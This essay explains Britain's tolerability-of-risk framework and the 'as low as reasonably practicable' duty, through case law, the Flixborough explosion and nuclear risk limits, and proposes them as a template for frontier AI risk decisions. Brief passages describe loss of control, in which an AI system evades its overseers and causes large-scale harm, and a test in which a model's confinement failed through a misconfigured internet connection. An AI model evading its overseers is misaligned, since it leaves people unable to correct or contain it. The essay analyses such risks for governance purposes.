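# Tolerability of risk and the ALARP duty as a template for frontier AI

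## What tolerable risk means and why the question arises for frontier AI

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses the tolerability of risk framework to decide which industrial dangers society should put up with. The framework sorts risks into three regions. Some risks are so high that the activity must change or stop, and some are so low that they need little further attention. People will live with the risks in between for the sake of a benefit, so long as whoever creates them keeps them down. The framework is accompanied by a legal duty to reduce risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). HSE devised the framework for nuclear power stations in the 1980s, later extended it to hazards from work in general, and still uses it with its principles unchanged.

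The framework helps a company decide whether to go ahead when it has applied every safeguard it has and some chance of disaster remains. Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems now face this decision several times a year. In August 2026 the American developer Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that its models would act against human intentions in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company also had no plan to release a more powerful internal model, though it was not slowing development broadly. In September Anthropic released a different model, Claude Fable 5.1, and again rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low rather than very low". Whatever the company's reasons for each decision, a "low" rating describes the size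 of a risk without establishing whether it is low enough to go ahead.

### Hazard, risk and what remains

A hazard is anything that can cause harm. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for the regulator's own staff, gives the example of water on a staircase, which is a hazard because someone could slip on it. The risk combines how likely someone is to slip with how badly they would be hurt.

People often use "risk" to mean only the second half of that definition. Spectators at a steeplechase may call a jump over a high fence "risky" when they think a fall is unlikely but would be nasty. The example comes from HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which the regulator revised in 1992 and which remains the fullest plain account of the ideas. Similarly, calling an AI model "dangerous" may mean that it is likely to do harm, or that it is unlikely to but could do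 a great deal. HSE's strict definition avoids this confusion by requiring anyone who states a risk to name the unwanted event and give the probability that it will happen, either within a set time or because of a particular situation. A risk of "one in a thousand" means nothing without the event, the people exposed and the period.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. A sober driver with a seat belt and good brakes can still die on a motorway. The only way to remove residual risk entirely is to stop the activity. HSE's guide for its staff tells them to expect that harm will sometimes occur even where a company has done everything the law requires, and calls this "an uncomfortable thought for many people".

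Individual risk is the yearly chance that a hazard kills a particular person. It depends heavily on who that person is. An average over the whole population would make hang-gliding look extremely safe because almost nobody does it, so hang-glider pilots can't use that average to judge their own risk.

Societal risk is the chance of a single event that kills many people, such as the sinking of a crowded ferry. It can be serious even where individual risk is small. A flood that would drown thousands once in many centuries adds little to any one resident's chance of dying this year. HSE observed that people take one disaster more seriously than the same number of deaths spread over separate accidents, and thought this was partly because a disaster does other damage. The Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986 disrupted the surrounding region, deprived the country of a power plant and its electricity,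 and spread fear abroad. Large accidents also raise the question of who was responsible for preventing them. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), which extended the framework beyond nuclear power, placed societal risk within a wider class of "societal concerns", meaning dangers that would damage trust in Parliament, government or the regulator if they came about. Its examples were nuclear power, railway travel and the genetic modification of organisms. The severe harms that people fear from AI belong in this class, since most of them would affect many people at once.

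### Why "tolerable" differs from "acceptable"

In HSE's usage, accepting a risk means being prepared to take it "pretty well as it is". Most people accept the risk of lightning, taking a few simple precautions and otherwise ignoring it. Tolerating a risk means living with it in return for a benefit, confident that someone is controlling it properly, while continuing to watch it and reduce it where possible. A family living near a chemical works may tolerate the danger because the works provides jobs and inspectors keep visiting. If the inspections stopped, the family would have reason to change its mind even if nothing inside the plant changed.

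Permission on these terms is provisional. It is also collective, which is open to objection. HSE refers to the willingness of "society as a whole" to live with a risk, and concedes that not everyone would agree without reservation to take the risk or to have others impose it on them. A dam endangers the people just below it, while its benefits reach people much further away. A resident below the dam who never agreed to it might fairly object that other people decided the risk was tolerable.

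HSE replies that because individuals do not choose these risks for themselves, final judgements about them belong to the people who bear them, with the best available technical advice, and to public debate, representative institutions and the courts. The 1992 text ends by leaving Parliament and the public, not the regulator, to weigh the benefits of nuclear power against its risks. This answer depends on the quality of those institutions, so "tolerable" loses much of its meaning where a company makes the judgement alone.

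HSE draws the three regions as a triangle, with risk increasing towards the top. Holmes, an HSE official giving personal views in *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*, writes that only extraordinary circumstances can justify an activity in the unacceptable region. An activity in the tolerable region may continue if society wants its benefits and if any further reduction in risk is impracticable or would take effort grossly out of proportion to the safety gained. In the broadly acceptable region, the remaining risk resembles those that people treat as trivial in daily life. The regulator will not usually ask for further precautions there, although the duty to take reasonably practicable ones still holds. HSE has set yearly probabilities of death as guidelines for the boundaries. It expects the boundaries to move, because public expectations change and a country at war may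 tolerate risks it would refuse in peacetime.

HSE applies different moral reasoning in different regions of the diagram. In the top region it uses what it calls an equity-based criterion, under which everyone has a right to a certain level of protection, whatever the benefits of the activity to others. Lower down it relies mainly on a utility-based criterion and compares what a precaution would cost with what it would achieve. This difference matters for a common defence of AI development, that the expected benefits in medicine, science and prosperity outweigh the dangers. In HSE's scheme that argument has force only once the risk has been brought below the top region, and a developer cannot use the benefits to show that the risk was never in that region.

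### Frontier AI and its partial safeguards

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable in existence, so the frontier moves as models improve. Discussion of the gravest dangers usually centres on three kinds of harm:

- **Cyberattack.** Criminals or hostile states use a model to break into computer systems, including those that run critical infrastructure.
- **Biological or chemical weapons.** A model gives someone the help they need to obtain a weapon that would otherwise be beyond them.
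- **Loss of human control.** An AI system evades the people responsible for it and causes large-scale harm on its own.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls loss of control the "more speculative" concern among these dangers, but by 2026 Anthropic was assessing it at length in its regular risk reports. It is also the harm that most resembles an industrial accident, in which a system does something its operators did not want. The other two fit less easily into a framework developed around accidents, because they usually need a human wrongdoer, and an attacker, unlike a worn valve, looks for the weakest point in a plant's defences.

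Koessler and colleagues point out that much of the danger could come from a small number of company decisions, such as whether to begin a large training run or release a finished model. Anyone who makes such a decision necessarily accepts some level of risk, even if they never state it. In Koessler and colleagues' example, releasing a system might add 0.01% to the chance that someone with hostile aims obtains a biological weapon by following its instructions, and a company that releases it accepts that added risk.

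Some risk remains because no single technique makes a frontier model safe. Developers train models to act as intended (alignment), test them for dangerous abilities, block certain requests, monitor what models do and confine them while they work. Each of these measures has gaps. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes a June 2026 release in which a less capable model answered queries on some sensitive topics. The company set the safeguards cautiously enough that they also caught some harmless requests, and they came into play in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. After testing its defences against misuse for hacking, Anthropic concluded that breaking them was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

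Confinement has failed more clearly. Anthropic disclosed that in one set of cybersecurity tests, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, when a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Earlier in the year, while developing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think the errors posed significant safety risks at that model's level of ability, but it judged the standard of rigour "insufficient for more capable future models".

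A developer in this position has to argue from several partial assurances. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) states that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that catastrophic harm from such misalignment, if it existed, is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Together these claims may support a low estimate of risk, but none of them rules out catastrophic harm.

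The estimate can go lower if the safeguards fail for separate reasons. Suppose three safeguards each miss one attack in ten. If their failures are independent, one attack in a thousand gets past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If all three share a blind spot, the figure could be close to one in ten. In nuclear plants, identical back-up components share the same design faults, so engineers add components of a different design, but this may bring only a modest gain for complex tasks. HSE cited experiments in which programmers working independently on the same problem sometimes made similar mistakes.

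Frontier developers currently make most of these judgements themselves. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it has written for managing catastrophic risk, "a voluntary framework". HSE is still developing its approach to AI, and the work it describes covers matters such as how AI interacts with machinery and how the industries it regulates use AI. Applying tolerability to frontier models therefore means borrowing a method from another field, and two features of frontier AI cast doubt on whether the method transfers.

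### Harm without a ceiling, probability without a record

A chemical works holds a known quantity of a known substance, so analysts can estimate how far a toxic cloud would drift and count the people within its reach. Nuclear accidents are harder to bound, but HSE could still choose a reference accident, one causing between 100 and 1,000 immediate or eventual deaths, and compare it with a major accident at the industrial installations on Canvey Island in the Thames estuary. HSE warned in 2001 that its criteria for accidents with many deaths might not be valid for dangers as different as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium, but even there the water in the reservoir or the size of the crowd limits the harm. Copies of an AI model, by contrast, can run wherever there are suitable computers, and there is no obvious limit to the harm that an engineered disease or a system beyond human control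 could do.

The difficulty shows up in the arithmetic. HSE used the word "detriment" for the cost of an accident multiplied by its probability, and suggested that in principle one could add up the detriments of all the accidents a plant might have:

total detriment = (p₁ × C₁) + (p₂ × C₂) + …

Here each p is the probability of one kind of accident and each C is its cost, including the value placed on lives. As long as every cost has an upper limit, a small enough probability makes its term negligible. If one cost has no limit, a very unlikely outcome can outweigh all the other terms, and the total then depends on the term that analysts know least about. Is any probability low enough to make such an outcome tolerable, and could cost-benefit analysis ever identify it?

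Any answer needs a probability, which is harder to estimate for frontier AI than for older industries. Nuclear engineers also had to estimate the chance of accidents that had hardly ever happened, but they could combine the failure rates of components, for which they had data, with assumptions about human error and other influences that were hard to measure. HSE concluded that good design could keep those influences from raising the probability of a large release of radioactivity by as much as a factor of ten. An AI model has no list of parts with known failure rates, and experience with one model may be a poor guide to the next. The record so far consists of incidents such as the mistaken internet connection, from which nobody can calculate the frequency of a catastrophe. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues described estimates of AI risk as "still highly unreliable". Ratings such as "low" avoid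 false precision, but they are hard to compare with a limit, and the same researchers found that regulators very rarely set limits in words alone.

When science understands a hazard poorly and the likelihood of harm is very uncertain, Holmes explains, HSE gives more weight to the consequences. For example, it assumed that work with genetically modified organisms carried a very high degree of risk, and demanded correspondingly stringent controls. For frontier AI, if the worst outcome has no limit, this approach could rule out any model with even a remote path to catastrophe, however strong its safeguards. Holmes also cautions against worst cases that bear little resemblance to reality, but without a failure record or an upper bound on the harm, developers and regulators have little basis for identifying them.

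## The legal duty to do what is reasonably practicable, from 1949

The duty to reduce risk is older than HSE and its three regions. From the late nineteenth century, Parliament gave employers in dangerous industries specific duties to protect their workers, but often required them to do only what was "reasonably practicable". How much that phrase excused became clear gradually, mostly through lawsuits over injured workers. The most influential lawsuit concerned a death in a coal mine.

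### The fall at Marine Colliery

Joseph Edwards, a timberman at the colliery, was walking along an underground road when a large part of its side fell and killed him. The cause was a "glassy slant", a hard, slippery mass that does not bind properly with the material around it. This one was a fossilised tree, and the trial judge found that no inspection could have revealed it. The road was only 400 yards long, and timber already supported about half of it. *The Emergence of Cost-Benefit Balancing* (Gilles, 2002), a history of how English courts began to weigh safety against cost, reports that the claim against the mine's owner, the National Coal Board, was simply that Edwards would have lived if the Board had timbered the whole road.

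The Coal Mines Act 1911 required owners to make the roof and sides of every such road secure, unless they could prove that this was not reasonably practicable. The Board argued that nothing had pointed to the hidden defect. It said that to guard against falls of this kind it would have to prop every road in every mine, including the safe ones, which would be "an altogether impossible burden". Lawyers for Edwards's side answered that cost was irrelevant to the proviso, which excused only accidents that the owner could not have prevented. They argued that a court should not hear evidence of what the timber would cost.

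The trial judge agreed with the Board, but in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949) all three judges of the Court of Appeal found against it. They still accepted that cost could be a defence. Lord Justice Asquith said that, before the accident, the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice involved in averting it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner escapes liability by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk being insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

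The legal-advice organisation CASCAIDr notes in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017) that the Board's officials had not considered whether they could reasonably support this road, even though more than half of the existing roads already had artificial support.

The judges disagreed about what the Board should have compared. Lord Justice Singleton looked only at the 400 yards where Edwards died, and saw no reason why the owners could not have secured the whole length when they made the road. Asquith was more willing to consider all the Board's roads together, since nobody could predict where a glassy slant would turn up, but he found too little evidence on either basis. Lord Justice Tucker looked mainly at the particular place, but gave some weight to everything else the owner had to do. The Board had taken over the country's mines less than a year before the accident, and Tucker suggested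 that it could have defended itself with a plan for securing all the roads in order of priority, but it offered none.

The choice of unit can decide a case, because timbering a few hundred yards is a modest job, whereas the trial judge called timbering every road "a stupendous undertaking". Gilles thinks the judges' disagreement and the lawyers' scant evidence on cost show that everyone involved was new to this kind of reasoning. Only Asquith spoke of gross disproportion, yet HSE quotes his words as the court's definition of "reasonably practicable".

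### Cost, wealth and stopping work

Asquith's test favours safety. HSE tells its staff to presume that an employer will adopt a precaution unless the cost is grossly disproportionate. It gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously would not. Between these extremes, an employer may have to pay for a measure that costs more than its benefits are worth. How much more depends partly on the size of the risk, and HSE has since suggested figures.

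The employer's ability to pay does not count in Asquith's test, which compares the risk with what the precaution demands, and that is the same for a struggling firm as for a rich one. Lord Justice Denning said in 1951, in a case about a window cleaner who fell 27 feet from a sill, that employers who could not afford adequate safeguards should not ask men to do the work. His remark is consistent with Asquith's test, but it is weaker authority than it sounds. The claim was for ordinary negligence, and the House of Lords upheld the result on the narrower ground that the firm should have told its cleaners to test the windows and supplied wedges to stop them closing.

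Courts have also considered what would be lost by stopping work as a precaution. In *Latimer v AEC*, another negligence case, a rainstorm flooded a factory that employed 4,000 people and left an oily film on the floor. The company spread all the sawdust it had, but a man working in an uncovered area slipped and crushed his ankle. The trial judge thought the company should have closed the factory, or at least that part of it. The Court of Appeal disagreed, as did the House of Lords in 1953. In the Court of Appeal, Singleton said that a fire would have obliged the company to shut, but that a slippery floor was not dangerous enough. He also complained that nobody had offered evidence of what closure would have meant for the night shift, or whether the factory was doing work of national importance. On this reasoning, the comparison includes the benefits that would be lost by stopping an activity.

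In 1954 the House of Lords reached the opposite result from *Edwards* in a very similar case, *Marshall v Gotham*. A roof fall had killed a miner, and the cause was again a geological flaw that nobody knew how to detect beforehand. Lord Reid held that an owner must take any practicable precaution unless, in all the circumstances, that would be unreasonable. He thought it would have been unreasonable to require props here, because the danger was very rare and props would have been expensive and troublesome without giving anything like complete protection. They might also have made miners feel safer than they were. Reid's approach is looser than a comparison of two quantities, and Lord Keith doubted that the proportion between risk and sacrifice could settle such cases by itself.

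### From detailed rules to broad duties

These cases arose under laws written for particular workplaces, which left gaps in protection, for example against noise. By the 1960s people had known for well over a century that prolonged loud noise causes deafness. *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011), a UK Supreme Court judgment on hearing loss in the knitting industry, recounts how slowly the law responded. A government committee under Sir Alan Wilson advised in 1963 that it was too early to legislate, because too strict a standard would waste industry's money and too lenient a one would lead employers to assume that meeting it was enough, even where serious hazards remained. Britain's first regulations specifically to protect factory workers' hearing came in 1974 and covered only factories with woodworking machines.

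In 1970 the government asked a committee under Lord Robens, then chairman of the National Coal Board, to review the whole system. Its 1972 report argued that Britain had too much safety law, most of it detailed, scattered across several statutes and quick to go out of date, and that the volume encouraged employers to think of safety as the inspectors' business. The committee placed the main responsibility on the people who create risks and those who work with them. It wanted one Act setting out broad duties, with regulations and codes of practice to supply detail where useful. Employers would then have to deal with a new hazard even if Parliament had not yet written a rule about it.

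Parliament adopted this approach in the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*. Section 2 requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of employees "so far as is reasonably practicable" (SFAIRP). Section 3 extends the protection to anyone else the business may affect, such as neighbours and passers-by. Under section 6, the makers and suppliers of equipment for use at work must test it and tell users how to use it safely. Designers and manufacturers must also carry out any research necessary to discover the risks it may pose. These duties make the business that creates a danger responsible for finding out about it. How far they apply to a company that trains an AI model is a separate question.

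HSE treats SFAIRP and ALARP as interchangeable except in formal legal documents, which must use the statute's words. ALARP emphasises how much risk is left, while SFAIRP emphasises how much the employer has done to reduce it. An employer therefore can't satisfy the duty just by showing that the remaining risk is small, if a cheap precaution would have made it smaller.

Breaking these duties is a crime. Elliott and Appleby write in *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* that more than 650 people a year were dying at work in the UK when the Act became law, and that the number later fell below 200. They attribute much of the fall to the Act but accept that social and economic trends may have helped. Coal mining and heavy industry shrank over the same decades, so the fall does not measure the effect of the law alone.

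### The burden of proof

In most criminal trials the prosecution must prove every part of its case. But where a duty is limited to what is "reasonably practicable", section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires the accused to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than they did. The House of Lords had already placed the same burden on employers under the Factories Act, by a majority, in *Nimmo v Alexander Cowan & Sons* (1968).

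In February 1975 an MP asked the government to move the burden of proof back to the prosecution, and the minister, Harold Walker, refused (Hansard, 1975). Walker said defendants would already have considered which precautions were practicable, because the duty itself required them to. This is Asquith's point about timing. An employer who did the analysis before the accident can show it to the court instead of having to reconstruct it afterwards.

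Defendants later argued that section 40 breached the presumption of innocence in the European Convention on Human Rights. The courts rejected this argument, and the House of Lords found the burden of proof proportionate in *R v Chargot* (2008). The burden matters most where the employer understands the process far better than any inspector could, because a prosecutor who had to identify the missing safeguard in an unfamiliar plant might never succeed.

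### When a danger counts as a risk

The accused has to justify its precautions only once the prosecution has shown that there was a risk. In 1993 the Court of Appeal ruled on a case against the Science Museum in London, whose cooling system contained legionella, the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease, and so posed a danger to the public. The prosecution did not need to show that the bacteria had harmed anyone. According to the legal database Casemine, in *Chargot Limited (t/a Contract Services) and others, R v*, the ruling established that "risk" includes the possibility of danger.

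*Chargot* took this further. Shaun Riley died in January 2003 when the dumper truck he was driving on a construction site tipped over and buried him under its load of soil. Nobody saw it happen, and the law firm CMS, in *R v Chargot*, notes that investigators never established the precise cause. A jury still convicted Riley's employer, the main contractor and a director. On appeal the defendants argued that the prosecution should have had to identify exactly what they had done wrong. The House of Lords held that the prosecution had only to prove a material risk arising from the work, and that the defendants then had to show they could not reasonably have done more.

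Lord Hope said the Act dealt with material risks that any reasonable person would recognise and guard against. It was not concerned with "trivial or fanciful" risks and did not aim to make workplaces entirely free of risk. Earlier the same year, the Court of Appeal had quashed the conviction of a headmaster whose three-year-old pupil had jumped from playground steps and hurt his head. The boy caught the infection MRSA in hospital and died. The judges thought jumping from the steps was an everyday risk of a kind the Act did not cover. The New Law Journal's *R v Porter* explains that they required a real risk but offered no objective test for deciding which risks are real.

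Whether anyone could have foreseen the danger also matters. Several earlier decisions had excluded foreseeability from the question of what was reasonably practicable, but CMS's *Health and Safety at Work Act* says the Court of Appeal allowed it again as evidence of how likely the harm was. Lord Justice Hughes, quoted by Local Government Lawyer, reasoned that it is hard to see how anyone could take steps against a danger they could not foresee. This does not excuse an employer who knows about a type of danger but not where it will occur. Miners had seen glassy slants before, including some in the road where Edwards died. An AI developer who knows that models sometimes act in unintended ways, but cannot say when, is in much the same position as the Board.

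The risks that employers should foresee change as knowledge grows. Mrs Baker, the claimant in the knitting case, had worked for 18 years in noise of about 85 decibels and lost a little of her hearing. An official code of 1972 had set a limit of 90 decibels for an eight-hour day. The Court of Appeal held that her workplace was unsafe because the noise had harmed her, and that what is objectively safe cannot change over time. A majority of the Supreme Court rejected this in 2011. Lord Mance reasoned that safety depended on the knowledge and standards of the day, so an average employer could rely on the code until the end of the 1980s.

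Two companies could not rely on the official limit for as long as other employers could, because by early 1983 they knew more than the average employer. One of them, Pretty Polly, had an internal memorandum from December 1982 that gave the risk of hearing damage after 40 years' exposure as 21% at 90 decibels, 10% at 85 and zero at 80. The court held both companies in breach of duty from 1985. A business with better information than its competitors may therefore have to act sooner than they do, even while it complies with the official limit.

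Mance also doubted Asquith's test. The Court of Appeal had said that an employer must show at least a "substantial disproportion" between cost and risk, which Mance called "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute. He had already decided the case on other grounds, so the remark did not overturn *Edwards*, and HSE still applies gross disproportion. Gross disproportion has only ever been a judge's reading of the law, but there is now a plan to define it in statute.

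### The European challenge

A European directive of 1989 required employers to ensure workers' safety in every aspect of their work, and did not limit this duty to what was reasonably practicable. In March 2005 the European Commission took the United Kingdom to the European Court of Justice, arguing that the proviso in British law gave employers an excuse that the directive did not allow.

The court dismissed the case in June 2007. According to the case summary *Commission v United Kingdom (Social Policy)*, it held that the directive stated a general duty of safety but did not specify any form of liability, and so did not make employers liable for accidents that were not their fault. It also found that the Commission had failed to show that the British proviso fell short of that general duty. HSE's *European Court supports UK safety laws* (2007) presented the result as an endorsement of British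 law, and the chair of the Health and Safety Commission welcomed it.

McDonald, in *Being reasonable*, reads the ruling narrowly, as a finding that the Commission had not argued its case clearly enough or supported it with enough evidence. The court did not decide that weighing money against workers' safety was the right way to protect them. McDonald warned that the dispute might return, because the Advocate General who advised the court supported dismissal but had reservations about how much the proviso let employers plead.

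### A duty without a number

Neither *Edwards* nor the 1974 Act sets a maximum level of risk. The duty depends on which precautions exist and what they cost, so it can become stricter while the danger stays the same. Suppose a sensor that would prevent a rare explosion costs £5 million, and a court would consider that cost grossly disproportionate to the risk. If the price falls to £50,000, the plant's owner may have to fit it. HSE expects employers to review new methods of control from time to time, but not to buy the best available whatever the price. It also accepts that bringing an old plant up to modern standards may not be reasonably practicable. The duty can also change with new evidence, so inspectors should press for stronger controls if a hazard proves much worse than people thought and accept weaker ones if it proves milder.

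This duty works well for a hazard with many possible safeguards. It gives less protection where every remaining precaution is very expensive or ineffective, because an employer who proves this has met the duty, however dangerous the work still is. A court could treat closure as the one precaution left, as Singleton would have done for a fire, but it would have to decide whether the danger was great enough to justify closure without any figure to guide it.

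## How Britain came to set limits on individual risk, 1974 to 1992

On 1 June 1974, as Parliament was extending the "reasonably practicable" duty to all employers, an explosion destroyed much of the Nypro chemical works at Flixborough in eastern England. In March, staff had found a cracked reactor leaking cyclohexane, a flammable liquid. They removed the reactor and joined its two neighbours with a bypass pipe so that production could continue. According to HSE's *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*, nobody made a drawing of the bypass, tested it under pressure or fully assessed what would happen if it failed. The bypass ruptured, and the escaping vapour exploded. Twenty-eight workers died, 18 of them in the control room. The main office block was empty because it was a Saturday.

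The official inquiry, quoted in The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On*, concluded that the most probable cause was a modification that "destroyed" the integrity of a well-designed plant. A pressure test would have cost little, so the new duty could have dealt with this failure without a numerical limit. The scale of the danger was harder to deal with. The people who designed and laid out the works had not considered that a major disaster might happen in an instant, and the blast injured 53 people outside the site. Even a careful owner could not reduce the chance of such an accident to zero, so someone had to decide what level of risk was too high.

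A study group of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, gave an early view on limits to individual risk in 1983. ICRP, the international commission that recommends limits on radiation exposure, summarised that view in its 1990 recommendations. The group thought it unacceptable to impose on a worker a continuing 1 in 100 chance of death each year. It was less sure about 1 in 1,000, which it said could "hardly be called totally unacceptable" if the worker knew about the risk, judged that it brought a benefit in proportion, and understood that everything reasonable had already been done to reduce it. The government's Advisory Committee on Major Hazards quoted the group's work, and HSE later drew on the committee's thinking when it advised on building near chemical plants.

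### How low is low enough?

The designers of Britain's first nuclear power stations had no way to calculate the chance of an accident. They made the parts very strong and added several layers of protection. Over the following decades engineers developed probabilistic safety analysis, which traces the sequences of failures that could release radioactivity and estimates the probability of each.

In a simplified example from HSE, the main pumps that supply water to the boilers fail once in 100 years, and the automatic shutdown fails once in 100,000 times it is needed. The chance that both fail is 1 in 10 million a year (1/100 × 1/100,000). HSE's assessors would ask for no further precautions against this sequence, unless a single event could cause both failures. For a more likely sequence, they might demand two emergency water supplies, one driven by electricity and the other by steam, so that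 a power cut could not disable both.

HSE warned against taking the results literally. In 1992 it considered one failure in about 10,000 demands the best that anyone could justifiably claim for software, because nobody could test a complex program on every possible input. A computer that shut down a reactor therefore needed a simpler, hard-wired backup. Frontier AI models are far more complex than those programs, so it is harder to support a claim that one will almost never fail.

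Once engineers could calculate the chance of an accident, they needed to know how low it had to be, but the 1974 Act did not specify a level. The issue became pressing when the state-owned Central Electricity Generating Board applied to build a nuclear power station, Sizewell B, on the Suffolk coast. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry, found differences between the Board's safety criteria and those of the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, the part of HSE that licensed reactors. According to ONR, today's nuclear regulator, he asked the two bodies to remove the avoidable inconsistencies.

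Layfield also thought the public had too little information to understand how nuclear safety was regulated. His 1986 report asked HSE to publish guidelines on the "tolerable levels of individual and social risk" from nuclear power stations, as a first step towards letting the public, experts and Parliament express a view. Many experts disliked the idea. Some thought the figures were too uncertain and too difficult for most people to grasp, and others said openly that the public only wanted to believe there was no risk. HSE disagreed and published *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* in February 1988. Holmes says it was meant to get beyond the premise that things are either safe or not safe.

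By July, 24 organisations and individuals had sent comments, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard. Another public inquiry, led by Michael Barnes into a proposed station at Hinkley Point in Somerset, then examined the document more closely. Barnes broadly accepted the document's account of the risks but wanted a stricter standard for the new station. HSE took his findings into account when it revised the document in 1992.

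### The four figures

All the figures in the revised document refer to one person's chance of dying in a year. HSE set separate criteria for accidents that kill many people.

| Yearly chance of death | Person protected | Status | Comparison or reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | A worker in any industry | Upper limit of what is tolerable | The most that large groups of British workers ordinarily accepted |
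| 1 in 10,000 | Any member of the public, from one large industrial plant | Upper limit of what is tolerable | Ten times stricter than for workers, and equal to the average risk of dying in traffic |
| 1 in 100,000 | Any member of the public, from a new nuclear station | Benchmark for new designs | Barnes's proposal, which HSE thought broadly achievable |
| 1 in 1 million | Any individual | Broadly acceptable | About the risk of being electrocuted at home |

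HSE based the workers' limit on the risk in the most dangerous ordinary jobs, such as cutting coal at the face, repairing roofs and working on offshore oil platforms. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers faced a higher risk. Gaps in the statistics made the comparison approximate.

For radiation workers, the limit can be converted into a dose. HSE estimated that each millisievert (a unit of radiation dose) added 5 in 100,000 to a person's chance of fatal cancer. At that rate, 20 millisieverts a year carries a risk of 1 in 1,000. The legal maximum for workers was still 50 millisieverts, a risk of 1 in 400. New estimates of the harm from radiation had made that maximum look too high, and HSE's parent body, the Health and Safety Commission, issued interim guidance that in effect limited workers to 20. Most received far less, and the average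 at power stations was usually below 2 millisieverts, a risk below 1 in 10,000.

Barnes had suggested another limit for workers, an average of 1 in 5,000 across each plant. HSE thought this was a useful check for managers but rejected it as a standard of tolerability, because the average depended on who was counted. A company could lower it by including office staff who were never near the radiation.

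The public's limit is stricter because workers know about the risk and have some choice about taking it, while people who live near a plant cannot choose whether to be exposed, and some are especially vulnerable. These are good reasons for a lower limit, but they do not explain why it should be ten times lower. HSE seems to have chosen the factor of ten first and then noticed that the resulting limit equalled, "as it happens", the average risk of dying in a traffic accident.

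Barnes proposed 1 in 100,000 as the limit of acceptable risk to the public. HSE interpreted this as his condition for accepting the Hinkley Point station and declined to apply it to every industrial plant in the country. It adopted the figure as the benchmark for new nuclear stations because engineers could broadly achieve it. Older reactors did not necessarily have to meet it, and their risks were harder to calculate because they had been designed before modern quality assurance. The Independent's *Nuclear disaster 'is million-to-one chance'* reported that HSE could not estimate the risks for older stations at all.

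HSE judged that a risk of 1 in a million does not worry people or change how they behave, provided that it brings some benefit and proper precautions are in place. It compared the chance to that of picking one particular grain from a pound of sugar. In 2001 HSE added that the yearly risk of death from all causes, averaged over a lifetime, is about 1 in 100, so a risk of 1 in a million adds very little.

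### Why meeting the limit is not enough

For serious hazards, HSE first fixes a level of exposure that is only just tolerable, and employers must then reduce exposure below that level wherever reasonably practicable. Where the law makes that level mandatory, as it does for radiation doses, an employer must comply even if the cost would put it out of business. The yearly risks of death in the table are guidelines without that legal force, though HSE treats the upper limits in much the same way when it judges whether an activity can continue.

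Because of the limit, a company cannot justify a very dangerous plant by arguing that further precautions would cost too much. The company also cannot treat the limit as a target, because the duty to reduce risk still applies below it. HSE expects the greatest effort just below the limit, where an employer may have to spend heavily for even a small reduction in risk. As the risk falls, the amount worth spending on the next reduction falls too.

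Suppose a woman lives near an existing chemical works where a large release of toxic gas is expected once in 1,000 years. The wind would carry the gas towards her house three times in ten, and one person in ten at that distance would die. If she is always at home, her risk of death is 3 in 100,000 a year (1/1,000 × 3/10 × 1/10). That is less than a third of the upper limit for the public but 30 times the broadly acceptable level, so the works may continue only if its owner has done everything reasonably practicable to reduce the risk.

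Suppose an automatic valve would make releases two-thirds less likely and bring her risk down to 1 in 100,000. If 200 people face the same risk, the valve would prevent an average of 0.004 deaths a year (200 × 2/100,000), or one death in 250 years. The owner must fit it unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to that benefit, even though the risk is already within the limit. After fitting it, the owner must still consider whether anything else is reasonably practicable.

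The same risk would be judged differently in other cases. A new nuclear station that exposed her to a risk of 3 in 100,000 would fail to meet its benchmark. HSE would also advise against building new homes beside hers, because it did so wherever a resident's yearly chance of receiving a dangerous dose exceeded 1 in 100,000. A dangerous dose could kill vulnerable people and would injure or severely distress most others. HSE took this approach because refusing a development before it starts costs relatively little, but it left existing residents like her with less protection than people who might have moved in next door.

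Her yearly risk adds up to about 1 in 1,100 over 30 years. The public's limit applies to each plant separately, so a second plant that exposed her to a yearly risk of 8 in 100,000 would raise her total above 1 in 10,000 even though neither plant exceeded the limit. And if the owner's estimate is ten times too low, the first plant alone exposes her to a yearly risk of 3 in 10,000, well inside the intolerable region. For this reason, HSE expected analysts to make cautious assumptions.

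### What people endured and what they agreed to

HSE drew its upper limits largely from risks that people already bore. But death rates among miners and roofers cannot show whether the workers knew the odds, thought the pay made up for the risk or could have found safer work. The Royal Society's group attached roughly these conditions to its figure of 1 in 1,000. Even informed workers may be taking the risk mainly for someone else's benefit. In *The Principle of Acceptable Risk*, Gadian asks whether it can ever be morally justifiable to expose a man to danger in a task that ultimately enriches society or other people.

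The comparison with traffic is weaker still. Drivers choose most of their journeys, benefit from them and have some control over the danger, while the neighbours of a chemical works may have no choice, benefit or control. HSE observed that people want risks imposed by others reduced to "very low levels indeed" compared with those they accept for themselves. Yet its upper limit for an imposed industrial risk is the same as the average risk from traffic, and the industrial risk is added to the traffic risk.

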